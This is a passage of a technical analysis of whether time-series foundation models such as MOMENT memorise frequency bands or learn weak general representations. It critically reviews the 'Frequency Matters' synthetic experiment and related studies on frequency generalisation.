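| | Reference | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The model pretrained on A has errors of 0.05 on A and 0.40 on B both when it has memorised the band and when B is harder for any model, so testing it alone can't distinguish the two cases, even with more test signals. If B is harder for any model, the reference model's error of 0.37 on B would show it. But B could also be easy for a network trained with labels and hard only for the pretraining method, for instance because the reconstruction loss gives little weight to faint, fast ripples. The reference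 error on B would then be low, and the results for the model pretrained on A would again look like a memorised band. Only the model pretrained on B can distinguish this case from memorisation.

The four errors of the pretrained models combine into a single measure of how much familiarity matters:

$$G=\tfrac12\big[e_B(\phi_A)+e_A(\phi_B)-e_A(\phi_A)-e_B(\phi_B)\big].$$

Here $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ are the encoders pretrained on A and B. Each band appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so if a band is harder by the same amount for both encoders, that amount cancels. In the table, $G$ is 0.35 for the memorised band and 0 for the other two explanations. Those two differ in their excess error in the seen bands, which averages 0.38 for the weak general representation and 0.03 when B is merely harder.

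Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, used a crossed design of this kind with four image collections: iNat21 (plants and animals), ImageNet, Places365 (scenes) and GLC20 (images taken from above). They pretrained the same network on a million images from each collection using SimCLR, which trains an encoder to match two altered versions of the same image, and then trained linear heads on the frozen encoders. The scores are accuracies, except for GLC20, where they are mean average precision.

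| Training | iNat21 | ImageNet | Places365 | GLC20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on iNat21 | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.416 | 0.707 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.373 | 0.644 | 0.486 | 0.716 |
| Pretrained on Places365 | 0.292 | 0.491 | 0.501 | 0.693 |
| Pretrained on GLC20 | 0.187 | 0.372 | 0.329 | 0.769 |
| Supervised from scratch | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.826 |

On each test collection, the encoder pretrained on that collection scores highest, by 12 points on iNat21 but by only 1.5 on Places365. Testing a single encoder can hide this advantage. The encoder pretrained on iNat21 scores higher on ImageNet, which it never saw, than on iNat21, so its scores alone would suggest that it does better on unfamiliar images.

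On iNat21, even the matching encoder is 30 points below the supervised network. Part of this gap may arise because the head has to learn 10,000 species and the supervised network trained on all 2.7 million images. But doubling the pretraining images from 500,000 to a million typically added less than 2 points, so a shortage of pretraining images probably explains little of the gap. A newer pretraining method, BYOL, still left a gap of about 25 points. Cole and colleagues also found that self-supervised encoders fall further behind supervised networks as the categories become finer. These results are consistent with an encoder that captures broad categories well but differences between similar species poorly, even in photographs of the kind it was pretrained on.

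### Memorising examples

In machine learning, "memorisation" usually means storing individual training examples. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, measure it for encoders pretrained without labels. Their score, SSLMem, uses the fact that such encoders learn to give similar representations to different views of one input, such as two crops of the same photograph. For an input $x$, the score is

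$$m(x)=\mathbb E\big[d(g(x'),g(x''))\big]-\mathbb E\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\big],$$

where $x'$ and $x''$ are random views of $x$, $d$ is the distance between two representations, $f$ is an encoder that had $x$ in its training data and $g$ is one that did not. If $x$ is easy, its views are close together under both encoders and the score is near zero. A high score means that the views are close only because the encoder trained on that particular input.

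Strictly, scoring each input requires separate encoders trained without it. Wang and colleagues instead trained $f$ and $g$ on 40,000 shared photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, plus 5,000 that only one of the two received. On a scale from −1 to 1, the score averaged 0.31 for photographs that only $f$ received, −0.31 for those that only $g$ received and 0.00 for the shared ones. It also averaged 0.10 for photographs that neither encoder trained on, where it should be near zero, so some of the 0.31 may not reflect memorisation.

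The photographs with the highest memorisation scores tend to be unusual, and they are useful for pretraining. Wang and colleagues removed between 500 and 16,000 of the most memorised photographs from a pretraining set of 25,000, and separately removed equal numbers at random. Removing the memorised ones lowered accuracy more, including on tasks from other image collections. In a similar test with ImageNet, removing 20,000 memorised images reduced the accuracy of a linear head from 69.9% to 66.5%, while random removal reduced it to 67.6%.

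Wang and colleagues conclude that memorisation is essential for good performance on later tasks. The removal experiments support a weaker claim, because they remove unusual photographs as well as the memory of them, and an encoder may need the variety those photographs provide. They also reduced memorisation directly, either by penalising similar representations of two views or by adding noise during training to protect privacy. Accuracy fell with both methods, but either could also damage an encoder in ways unrelated to memorisation.

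An encoder can memorise a band without memorising any example in it. Suppose an encoder trains on an endless stream of slow signals with no repeats. Leaving out any single signal would change almost nothing, so every SSLMem score would be near zero, yet the features might still fail on fast signals. To detect this, the experimenter has to leave out the whole band. Conversely, an encoder could memorise a few odd signals and still represent frequency well in every band.

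*A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) examines an extreme case of example memorisation, a network that had learned ImageNet with randomly shuffled labels, which it can do only by storing the answers. The paper records which connections were strongly active for each class. The average difference between classes was 0.012, close to the 0.008 of an untrained network, compared with 0.365 for a network trained on correct labels. On artistic renderings of the same kinds of objects, the correctly trained network's figure fell to 0.064. It had therefore learned something shared by the images in each class, which was much less distinct in the new style. This resembles a memorised band, but the renderings may also be harder for any network, and the comparison can't rule that out without a network trained on renderings.

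### Interpolation and extrapolation

It is tempting to describe a memorised band as an ability to interpolate but not to extrapolate. This depends on what counts as lying between the training examples. The usual geometric definition treats each input as a point in space. A new input is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, meaning that some weighted average of them equals it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition models with more than about 100 input dimensions almost never interpolate. (They set aside another use of the word, in which a model "interpolates" if it fits its training data without error.)

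The argument starts from a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of the training points unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ of them. For windows of 512 measurements, that threshold is roughly $2\times10^{74}$ signals. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains this geometrically: most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its boundary. New points therefore fall outside the hull even if they come from the same distribution as the training points.

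Real signals don't fill a ball, but Balestriero and colleagues show that data with few underlying degrees of freedom can have the same problem if the data curve through many dimensions. For example, every weighted average of 5-cycle and 7-cycle sine waves has zero power at 6 cycles, so a 6-cycle wave lies outside their convex hull, although 6 is between 5 and 7.

Extrapolation also occurs in learned feature spaces. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected subsets of the 512 features of a network pretrained on ImageNet. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. With 20 features, 26% were, and with 30, only 1%. *Over-parameterization* (2022) similarly finds that classifying images requires extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space, though only to a limited extent.

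According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), the AI researcher François Chollet proposes a different criterion. He holds that natural data lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface, and he asks whether a new input lies between known ones along that surface. Sine waves of the same height form such a surface, with frequency and starting point as its coordinates, and the 6-cycle wave does lie between the other two on it. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolations from the hull but close to interpolations on the surface.

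The hull is the wrong test for memorised bands because it would count nearly every new signal as an extrapolation, whether or not the model had seen its band. Frequency is a better scale because the experimenter controls it. But an encoder may not represent neighbouring frequencies similarly, so experiments are needed to show whether it can handle signals in the gap between two seen bands.

### Three hard cases

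The first case is an encoder that is only a table of stored signals. It represents a new signal by its similarity to each stored one, and the head averages the frequencies of the closest matches. With their phases aligned as well as possible, waves of 5 and 5.25 cycles have a correlation of about 0.90, but waves of 5 and 6 cycles have none. The table therefore works if it has an entry every quarter of a cycle, with several phases for each frequency. If the entries cover only 2 to 10 cycles, a 50-cycle wave resembles none of them, and the head has no useful matches to average. If the table stores fast signals instead, the error is low in the fast band rather than the slow one. This fits the definition of a memorised band, as it should.

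Extending the table to the whole range from 1 to 256 cycles, with 16 starting points per frequency, takes about 16,000 signals and makes the excess error small throughout. By Freeborn's criterion this is still close to pure memorisation, because the table grows with the number of cases it covers. The Fourier transform handles all of them with one short formula. We therefore can't tell from excess error how an encoder produces its features, only where they work.

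The opposite case is an encoder that counts cycles exactly up to a limit, say 30, and gives the same output for anything faster. It stores no signals, yet its error is 0 on A and 1 on B. The effect of pretraining on B depends on where the limit comes from. If the limit is built into the network's design, the encoder still fails on B, and so does a reference model of the same design. A band that is harder for any model would produce the same pattern. A reference model of another design might succeed on B, which would show that the design is at fault.

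If instead the limit is the highest frequency in the pretraining data, the encoder pretrained on B counts up to 60 and succeeds in both bands. Then $G$ is 0.5, higher than for the memorised band in the table, although only one of the two encoders fails anywhere. An experimenter should therefore report all four errors, not only their combination. Adding fast signals to slow pretraining data would fix the failure, as it would for a memorised band, but adding slow signals to fast ones would not help.

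The last case is a held-out band between two seen ones. Suppose the pretraining data cover 2 to 20 and 40 to 60 cycles, and the test signals have 20 to 40. If the encoder does well on both sides of the gap but badly inside it, a general difficulty with fast signals can't explain the failure, because signals of 40 to 60 cycles are faster still. Failure in a gap is better evidence of memorised bands than failure beyond the highest seen frequency. Success in the gap is less informative, because the encoder may still fail at 100 cycles.

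Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, found both outcomes in small language models trained on sums and differences of the digits 0 to 9. They withheld the four problems that combine 5 and 7, such as 5+7, and tested each model ten times on each problem. The smallest model, with about 1,500 weights, got all 40 attempts right. Three larger models, with 5,000 to 10 million weights, got none right, though they correctly answered the problems they had trained on. On problems with numbers up to 19, the smallest model scored 0% on addition and under 5% on subtraction.

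So one model can fill a gap and still fail just outside the range, while another can fail even in the gap. However, only four problems were withheld, and Barron and White reported each model at its best point in training, chosen partly by its results on those same problems. The models had also never seen a two-digit number in a question, so they may have failed on numbers above 9 because of the format rather than the size of the numbers.

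### Where the explanations merge

A representation that works only in certain bands is not general, so a memorised band is also a weak general representation in the ordinary sense. The definitions separate the two by the excess error in the seen bands, which can vary continuously from small to large. The iNat21 results show a mixture. Pretraining on matching images gained 12 points over the next best collection, but a 30-point gap remained. *Frequency Matters* (Wang, Ennadir and colleagues, 2025) identifies spectral shift as a key factor in the failures of time series foundation models. This explains the part of the error that depends on familiarity, but does not establish how well the encoder performs on familiar frequencies.

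The two explanations also become hard to tell apart when the pretraining data are very broad. Freeborn argues that deep networks often have a "fractured" understanding, made up of fragments that are each reliable in their own area. An encoder pretrained on ten adjacent bands could have a separate set of features for each band and still have a small excess error across the whole range. Its errors would look like those of an encoder with a single general method until someone tested it on a frequency outside all ten bands.

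Which explanation a test supports can also depend on how far the unseen band is from the pretraining band. If features learned on signals of 2 to 10 cycles keep working up to 15 cycles, the encoder will seem general when tested at 11 to 15 cycles but will seem to have memorised a band when tested at 40 to 60. Measuring the excess error at many frequencies, instead of in two bands, would show where the features stop working and whether that point depends on the pretraining data.

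## The experiment with seen and unseen frequency bands

*Frequency Matters* tests the idea of memorised bands on MOMENT, a published model. Wang and colleagues, at the mobile game company King, had found that MOMENT predicted players' behaviour worse than models trained specifically for that task. They suspected spectral shift, because the dominant frequencies in the game data seemed to differ from those in MOMENT's pretraining data. To test this, they generated synthetic signals in seen and unseen bands and measured how well a frozen encoder represented each.

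### Predicting what players will do

The game task is to predict a player's behaviour over the next 30 days from up to 512 rounds completed in the previous 30 days. Each round has 32 measurements, such as the level's difficulty, the number of moves and the player's stock of boosters (items that help to clear a level). The two labels are whether the player buys anything and a score for how intensively they play.

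The main dataset spans 226 days and about 40,000 players. Wang and colleagues say it has 824,208 series, but this is probably the training set alone, because it forms a 70/15/15 split with the 178,279 validation series and 176,632 test series. The test series come from players who are not in the training set. Another 34,279 series come from a 28-day period about two months after the main dataset ends.

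Wang and colleagues compared four models. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabNet, a neural network for tables, received features aggregated over time. PatchTST, a network that cuts a series into patches as MOMENT does, learned the task from the series themselves. The fourth model, MOMENT-small, has about 40 million weights, which they kept frozen while they trained a small head.

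| Model | Purchase accuracy, new players | Purchase accuracy, later period | Engagement error, new players | Engagement error, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.841 | 0.801 | 1.200 | 1.310 |
| TabNet | 0.836 | 0.795 | 1.304 | 2.140 |
| PatchTST | 0.939 | 0.921 | 0.518 | 0.711 |
| MOMENT-small | 0.758 | 0.701 | 2.250 | 2.854 |

The engagement errors are mean squared errors. Wang and colleagues rescaled the engagement scores to protect business information and don't report their variance, so it is unclear whether an error of 2.250 is better than always predicting the average. The purchase results are easier to interpret. MOMENT ranks a player who buys above one who doesn't 79% of the time, against 98% for PatchTST and 50% for guessing. Its features therefore carry some information about purchases, but much less than PatchTST extracts from the same series.

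All four models do worse on the later period. MOMENT loses more accuracy than the others (5.7 points, against 1.8 for PatchTST), but its engagement error grows less than PatchTST's or TabNet's (27%, against 37% and 64%). Most of MOMENT's deficit is already present on new players from the original period, so changes in the game or its players over time can't be the main cause.

### Differences other than frequency

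PatchTST learned all its weights from labelled player data, while MOMENT learned only its head from that data. This difference alone may explain some of the 18-point gap in accuracy between them. Fully fine-tuning MOMENT would show how much. Training the same network from random weights on the player data would show what MOMENT's design can achieve on this task without pretraining.

MOMENT also discards information that probably matters for purchases. It rescales each window, so it can't distinguish two series that differ only in level, as Goswami and colleagues found. A player with about 50 boosters and a player with about 5 produce the same rescaled series if their stocks rise and fall in proportion. A measurement that stays constant within a window, as the type of device usually does, becomes a row of zeros. XGBoost uses aggregated features, which can preserve these levels.

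XGBoost's result fits poorly with an explanation based on frequency. Its inputs are aggregated over time, which removes most of the information about rhythm, yet it is 8 points more accurate than MOMENT. Much of what predicts a purchase must therefore be available without representing frequency. PatchTST is a further 10 points more accurate. This lead suggests that the order of events also matters, but it isn't evidence that frequency does.

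MOMENT may also do worse because it encodes each of the 32 measurements separately. If the head is linear, it can only add up their contributions, so it can't learn, for instance, that running out of boosters matters more on a hard level. Decision trees learn such combinations easily. This is a less convincing explanation of the gap to PatchTST, whose original design also encodes each measurement separately.

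The evidence that the game data contain frequencies unseen in pretraining is weak. Wang and colleagues compared the game data's dominant frequencies with those of two pretraining datasets, FordA and FaultDetectionA, and found them very different. But MOMENT's pretraining collection, the Time Series Pile, combines more than 200 datasets, including 159 from the archive that contains those two. A band missing from FordA and FaultDetectionA could be common in the others.

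Frequency is also an odd scale for these data, because each step is a round of the game rather than a fixed amount of time. A window of 512 rounds covers about 30 days for someone who plays 17 rounds a day and 4 days for someone who plays 128, so a daily habit appears at about 30 cycles per window for the first player and 4 for the second.

Wang and colleagues say that spectral shift explains the gap "at least in part" and acknowledge that other kinds of shift matter too. The synthetic test is important because the game task can't show how much of the gap spectral shift explains.

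### How the synthetic test works

The test starts from a real dataset that was part of MOMENT's pretraining data. In the main experiment there are six. FordA, FordB, FaultDetectionA and FaultDetectionB contain sensor readings, and ElectricDevices and SmallKitchenAppliances contain records of electricity use. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues followed the same steps:

1. They applied the Fourier transform to every series and kept its five dominant frequencies. The range of these frequencies across the dataset is the seen band.
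2. They moved the whole band up by an amount $\delta$, far enough that the two bands don't overlap. This is the unseen band.
3. They generated signals of typically 512 steps in each band. Each signal is a sum of sine waves with random starting points and a little noise, and the frequencies are drawn evenly from the band.
4. They labelled each signal with the sum of its frequencies and standardised the labels.
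5. They froze MOMENT-small and trained a linear head to predict the labels, then measured its error on held-out signals.

Wang and colleagues used the real datasets only to choose the bands. Every result comes from running synthetic signals through the same frozen encoder. They trained heads "on each synthetic variant", so the head for an unseen band learned from signals in that band, which is a strength of the design.

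The details of the labels and bands are in an appendix. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS 2025 workshop on Recent Advances in Time Series Foundation Models, whose *Call for Papers* (2025) limited submissions to four pages and did not require reviewers to consider appendices. The appendix defines an unseen signal more loosely than the main text, as one with at least one dominant frequency outside the usual range. It also mentions randomised bands and bands containing only low frequencies. The paper does not report separate results for these variants, so the analysis below follows the main text.

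### Why the labels are comparable

Faster signals have larger labels, which could make the errors in the two bands impossible to compare. Standardising the labels solves this problem. Suppose each signal contains $K$ waves, with frequencies $f_1,\dots,f_K$ drawn independently and evenly from a band that starts at $a$ and has width $w$. The label is $y=f_1+\dots+f_K$, with mean and variance

$$\mathbb E[y]=K\left(a+\frac w2\right),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(y)=\frac{Kw^2}{12}.$$

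The variance depends on the width of the band but not on where it starts. Moving the band up by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to every frequency and $K\delta$ to every label, so the mean rises by $K\delta$ and the variance stays the same. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the labels in the seen band, a standardised label in the unseen band is

$$\tilde y_{\text{unseen}}=\frac{(y+K\delta)-(\mu+K\delta)}{\sigma}=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}=\tilde y_{\text{seen}}.$$

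The two sets of standardised labels therefore have the same distribution, not only the same mean and variance. For example, if each signal has five waves and the band moves from 2 to 10 cycles per window up to 42 to 50, the average label rises from 30 to 230, but the standard deviation stays at 5.2. A label of 35 in the lower band and one of 235 in the upper band both become 0.97.

This works only if Wang and colleagues standardised the labels within each band. Their formula doesn't specify this, but their reported errors show that they did. If they had pooled equal numbers of seen and unseen labels before standardising them, most of the variance would be between the bands, and always guessing a band's own average would give an error of at most $1/(1+3K)$, which is 0.06 for five waves and 0.25 for a single wave. All their reported errors are 0.333 or higher.

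The derivation also assumes that every signal has the same number of waves. If signals in the example had four or five waves at random, the number of waves would account for 27% of the variance of the labels in the lower band and 96% in the upper band. The head could then do well on signals in the upper band by counting waves, without measuring their frequencies precisely. The looser definition in the appendix could cause a similar problem, because a signal's label would depend heavily on how many of its waves lay outside the usual range.

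Under the main text's definition, standardisation rules out a label shift between the two bands, so a higher error on the unseen signals can't come from larger or more widely spread labels. Each band also has its own head, so the error can't come from a head having to predict labels outside its training range.

The two bands can still differ in difficulty even though their labels are equal. Going from 5 to 6 cycles per window shortens the period from 102.4 steps to 85.3, while going from 45 to 46 shortens it only from 11.4 to 11.1. The label changes by the same amount, but an encoder that measures the length of a cycle needs far more precision to detect the second change. If the waves have equal heights, the label is close to $K$ times the power-weighted average frequency, so a head that received the power at each frequency from a Fourier transform could calculate the label as a weighted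 sum in either band. The fast signals therefore contain the information needed to calculate the label, though MOMENT's design may make it harder to extract.

### Reading the errors

Wang and colleagues ran each experiment three times. The table gives the mean squared errors with their standard deviations. Always guessing the average label gives an error of about 1, so 1 minus the error is roughly the share of the labels' variance that the head explains. The last two columns show this share.

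| Dataset that set the bands | Error, seen | Error, unseen | Explained, seen | Explained, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.333 ± 0.010 | 0.366 ± 0.005 | 67% | 63% |
| FordB | 0.333 ± 0.010 | 0.358 ± 0.008 | 67% | 64% |
| ElectricDevices | 0.644 ± 0.002 | 0.952 ± 0.003 | 36% | 5% |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 0.691 ± 0.059 | 0.877 ± 0.017 | 31% | 12% |
| FaultDetectionA | 0.689 ± 0.001 | 0.942 ± 0.004 | 31% | 6% |
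| FaultDetectionB | 1.129 ± 0.172 | 2.005 ± 0.266 | None | None |

The error is higher in the unseen band for all six datasets, as Wang and colleagues predicted. The difference is small for FordA and FordB, where the head explains about two-thirds of the variance in the seen band and 3 or 4 percentage points less in the unseen one. If the encoder's features worked only in familiar bands, the error in the unseen bands of these two datasets should have been much higher.

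For ElectricDevices and FaultDetectionA, the head does little better in the unseen band than always guessing the average label. Its mean absolute errors are 0.79 and 0.78, while guessing the average gives about 0.80 for a bell-shaped standardised label. These are the most striking results in the study, but the same encoder also represents the seen bands of these datasets poorly, since the head explains only about a third of the variance there.

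The FaultDetectionB result is weak evidence about the encoder, because the head does worse than a constant prediction even in the seen band. A linear head can always score about 1 by ignoring its input and predicting the average, so a score well above 1 means that something went wrong in training the head. For instance, it may have fitted noise in too few examples. The large differences between runs also suggest a training problem. The rise from 1.129 to 2.005 is the largest in the table, but it shouldn't count as evidence of memorised bands.

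None of the six datasets shows the clear pattern of a memorised band, which would be a low error in the seen band and a high error in the unseen band. The error hardly rises in the unseen band when the seen error is fairly low, and it rises a lot only when the seen error is already high. MOMENT also has a lower error in FordA's unseen band (0.366) than in the seen bands of the four non-Ford datasets (0.644 to 1.129), which would be surprising if familiarity were the main influence on its performance.

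A weak general representation would explain the high errors in the seen bands, and it would fit the difficulty Pandey and colleagues had recovering frequency from MOMENT. But the bands may also differ in difficulty. In a narrow band, the waves have similar frequencies and are hard to separate. If their heights vary, which the appendix allows, a faint wave affects the label as much as a strong one. Without a reference error for each band, we cannot tell how much of an error of 0.644 in a seen band comes from the encoder. If no network of this design could get below 0.6 in that band, the encoder would be nearly as good as possible there, and the result would look much more like memorisation.

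Wang and colleagues also trained heads on the easier task of telling whether a signal belonged to the lower or upper half of its band. They split the signals at the median, so guessing is right about half the time. This experiment included two more datasets, ECG5000 (heartbeats) and SwedishLeaf (outlines of leaves).

| Dataset that set the bands | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|
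| FordA | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| FordB | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| ElectricDevices | 78.5% | 65.0% |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| FaultDetectionA | 76.6% | 65.1% |
| FaultDetectionB | 44.4% | 47.2% |
| ECG5000 | 80.9% | 59.1% |
| SwedishLeaf | 68.9% | 60.0% |

They describe these results as following a similar trend to the regression results, but this is true of only some datasets. ElectricDevices and FaultDetectionA again show large drops, and ECG5000 has the largest, at 22 points. On FordB and SmallKitchenAppliances, however, accuracy is higher in the unseen band. The gain for SmallKitchenAppliances is uncertain, because the unseen accuracy varied by 4 points between runs, but there is no sign of the drop seen in the regression task. On FaultDetectionB, accuracy is close to chance in both bands.

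So the encoder does represent some of the unseen bands much worse than the corresponding seen ones. Whatever the cause, someone who puts a linear head on MOMENT-small and applies it to signals in those bands should expect poor results.

### From higher errors to memorised bands

Wang and colleagues argue that poor results on the unseen signals would suggest that the model had "memorized patterns associated with specific frequency bands" instead of learning general representations. The argument needs these premises:

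- MOMENT's pretraining data covered the seen bands but not the unseen ones.
- The head could make equally good use of the encoder's features in both bands.
- The bands would be equally hard for MOMENT if it had seen both.
- The error is substantially higher in the unseen bands.

The results support the last premise for only some datasets. The premise about the head is plausible for every dataset except FaultDetectionB, since each head was trained on signals from its own band and on comparable labels. The other two premises, about what MOMENT had seen and how hard the bands are, have much weaker support.

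Goswami and colleagues pretrained MOMENT on the training parts of all the datasets in the Time Series Pile together. A band counts as unseen if it lies outside the dominant frequencies of one dataset, but it may appear in many of the other pretraining datasets. For example, ElectricDevices' unseen band could overlap with FordA's seen band. The same fast signal would then count as unseen in one comparison and seen in the other, although the encoder would give it the same representation both times.

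The word "unseen" is too strong even within a single dataset. Wang and colleagues kept each unseen band inside the overall frequency range of the original series, so the real signals could have some power at those frequencies, though not enough to be dominant. They use the more accurate phrase "unseen or underrepresented" in their closing discussion.

The seen bands may not match the pretraining data exactly either. Goswami and colleagues found that most of the classification datasets consist of series shorter than 512 steps, and MOMENT fills the rest of the window with zeros. A 10-cycle wave in a series of 128 steps has a period of 12.8 steps. A synthetic signal that fills all 512 steps can match that wave's number of cycles or its period, but not both.

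If MOMENT had seen some of the bands classed as unseen, the measured difference between covered and uncovered bands would usually understate the effect of familiarity, which favours Wang and colleagues' argument. But this kind of mistake wouldn't explain why the difference is so large for the unseen bands in ElectricDevices and FaultDetectionA. If MOMENT had seen those bands elsewhere in the Pile, something other than a lack of exposure must account for the high errors.

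The errors on unseen bands could be higher simply because the signals are faster. In the main text's design, every unseen band lies above its seen band. A bias towards low frequencies, like the one *FreIE* reports in forecasting models, would therefore raise the errors on unseen bands whatever the pretraining data. All six regression results agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all use the same encoder and move the band in the same direction.

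Placing some unseen bands below the seen ones could separate the effect of frequency from that of familiarity. This is possible for datasets whose dominant frequencies are high. A higher error in the slower, unseen band would favour unfamiliarity as the explanation, while a lower error would favour a general difficulty with fast signals. The test needs no new pretraining, but the unseen bands must be missing from the whole Pile. A researcher could compute the Pile's full spectrum and look for such bands in the gaps between well-covered ones.

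An untrained copy of MOMENT would be another control, like the untrained GPT-2 for Sentiment140. If heads trained on its random features also did worse on the fast signals, by about the same amount, pretraining would not be needed to explain the difference. If the difference appeared only after pretraining, that would rule out a difficulty built into the network, but the pretraining objective could still make fast signals harder whatever the corpus.

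The decisive missing experiment is to pretrain a second copy of the network only on the upper band, which would complete the crossed design. Wang and colleagues changed the frequency of the test signals but not which frequencies the encoder was pretrained on, so any two bands that differ in exposure also differ in frequency.

### Evidence from other models

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one configuration of one model, and that sums of sine waves leave out many features of real data, such as irregular sampling and sudden bursts of activity. A larger MOMENT model might behave differently, as might Chronos, which learns to predict what comes next. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* removes frequency information from individual layers of one version, Chronos-Bolt, to see whether the model relies on it, which Wang and colleagues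 did not test in MOMENT. But it also uses a model with fixed pretraining data, so it has the same difficulty separating the effects of exposure from those of frequency.

An earlier study, *Beyond Data Scarcity* (2024), did vary the frequencies seen in training. It trained forecasting models on sine waves, then repeatedly added waves of other frequencies to the training data and retrained the models, measuring the error on the same sine wave each time. It concludes that forecasting models may struggle with frequencies missing from their training data, even in examples this simple. Since the test wave stays the same, its speed can't explain the changes in error, which makes the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues more plausible. However, these models learned from a handful of sine waves, whereas a foundation model pretrained on hundreds of datasets has far more opportunity to learn features that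 carry over to new frequencies.

Results from real data give some further support to an explanation based on spectral shift. *Does Cross-Domain Pre-Training Truly Help Time-Series Foundation Models?* finds that pretraining on data from other fields improves performance in some fields and severely harms it in others, and attributes the harm to differences in sampling frequency and in how the series evolve. Sampling frequency determines where a rhythm falls in cycles per window, so a difference in sampling frequency shifts the spectrum. But the two kinds of difference occur together in real data, and the paper also describes many of the effects as counterintuitive.

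Showing convincingly that MOMENT memorised frequency bands would not by itself explain its failure on the game data. In the synthetic task, the head outputs frequency, so any weakness in representing frequency directly raises the error. But whether a player buys a booster may depend much more on how many they have left. Wang and colleagues could look for a link by testing whether MOMENT, but not PatchTST, does worse on players whose activity has less familiar frequencies. The data should contain enough variation for this test, since the time per round and the number of rounds per day vary greatly between players.

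Wang and colleagues suggest two changes to pretraining. One is to cover more frequencies, by sampling the data differently or altering copies of existing signals. The other is to add a training task in which the model predicts a signal's dominant frequency band. The first addresses the problem of memorised bands and the second that of a weak general representation, so pretraining one copy of MOMENT with each change would also help identify the cause. If only the broader data reduced errors in the unseen bands, and errors in the seen bands stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the missing frequencies were responsible.

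## Other causes of failure on unfamiliar frequencies

Wang and colleagues moved their test signals to other frequencies but did not change the model. Researchers have also varied what a model trains on, how it cuts a signal into patches and which errors its training penalises. Any of these can make a model fail on some frequencies, and the errors can look the same whatever the cause.

### Training without the target frequency

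*Beyond Data Scarcity* uses the term "frequency generalization" for a model's ability to perform well on frequencies missing from its training data. To measure it, the researchers trained each of six forecasting models (GPT4TS, MOMENT, PatchTST, TTM, Timer and UniTime) twice, once with and once without a sine wave that repeats every 24 steps, like a daily cycle in hourly data. They then tested both versions on that wave. All six models had clearly larger errors when the wave was missing from training.

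Only the training data differ between the two versions, so a lack of exposure must have caused the extra error. The result is consistent with memorised bands, but it doesn't show that the encoder failed. The researchers trained each model as a whole, so the head may have failed instead.

In a second comparison, the researchers trained the six models on public datasets of real data that covered every sampling rate in the test data except one reading per 15 minutes. The test data included electricity transformer readings taken hourly (ETTh1) and every 15 minutes (ETTm1). They also trained each model on 5,000 synthetic series built from the expected daily cycle and its harmonics (waves two and three times as fast), a method they call Freq-Synth. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over forecasts of 96 to 720 steps.

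| Model | Real training data, hourly test | Real training data, 15-minute test | Synthetic training data, hourly test | Synthetic training data, 15-minute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4TS | 0.620 | 1.189 | 0.456 | 0.426 |
| MOMENT | 0.690 | 0.848 | 0.519 | 0.474 |
| PatchTST | 1.894 | 1.255 | 0.463 | 0.430 |
| Timer | 0.723 | 1.267 | 0.528 | 0.480 |
| TTM | 0.618 | 1.253 | 0.486 | 0.454 |
| UniTime | 0.924 | 1.138 | 0.507 | 0.455 |

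After training on real data, five of the six models did worse on the 15-minute readings, and most of them barely beat a forecast that repeats the last value (1.271). The models trained on synthetic data did slightly better on the 15-minute readings than on the hourly ones, so the 15-minute readings aren't harder in themselves. A day lasts 96 steps in the 15-minute data and 24 in the hourly data, so the unfamiliar cycle is the slower one, and a bias towards low frequencies can't explain the failure. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the unseen band was always faster.

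The good results with synthetic data show that the models needed the right period, but not that they learned to recognise frequencies in general. Freq-Synth gives the model the length of the cycle in advance, and simply repeating the last day, with no training, gives an error of 0.489 on the 15-minute data. On exchange rates, which have no dependable cycle, all six models did worse with the synthetic data than with the real data.

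The researchers also trained three of the models on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. Errors were lowest when the training and test datasets' spectra had a correlation of at least 0.9. A shared subject, such as energy, helped less consistently. Even training on the same transformer readings at a different sampling rate helped less than training on unrelated data with a similar spectrum.

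Published foundation models show a similar pattern. When the researchers gave pure sine waves to the released versions of TimesFM, Timer and TTM, the forecasts were reasonable for periods of 24 and 12 steps and much worse for most others. Hourly data make up more than 62% of TimesFM's pretraining data, so 24-step cycles should be very common in it. The researchers show poor forecasts even for a period of 25 steps. A 512-step window contains 20.5 cycles at that period and 21.3 at a period of 24, a difference far too small to make the wave itself harder to forecast.

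This looks more like a memorised band than anything in the MOMENT-small results, and the band would be very narrow. But the researchers did not control the pretraining data of these models, and a model's design could favour certain periods. If its patches were 48 or 96 steps long, each would hold a whole number of 24-step and 12-step cycles but not of 25-step ones. Pretraining the same networks on data with a 25-step cycle would distinguish the two explanations, because the favoured periods should change with the data only if the band was memorised.

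### When extra frequencies hurt

Adding missing frequencies to the pretraining data can create another problem, which *Beyond Data Scarcity* describes as "frequency confusion". A model does worse on a target frequency because its training data also include other, unrelated frequencies. When the researchers added waves with other periods to training data that still included the 24-step wave, the error on that wave rose for all six models, though only mildly for some.

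A model that could identify the frequency of its input accurately would continue the correct wave, and the extra waves would do little harm. Frequency confusion therefore fits a weak general representation better than memorised bands. It could also result from too small a network or too little training.

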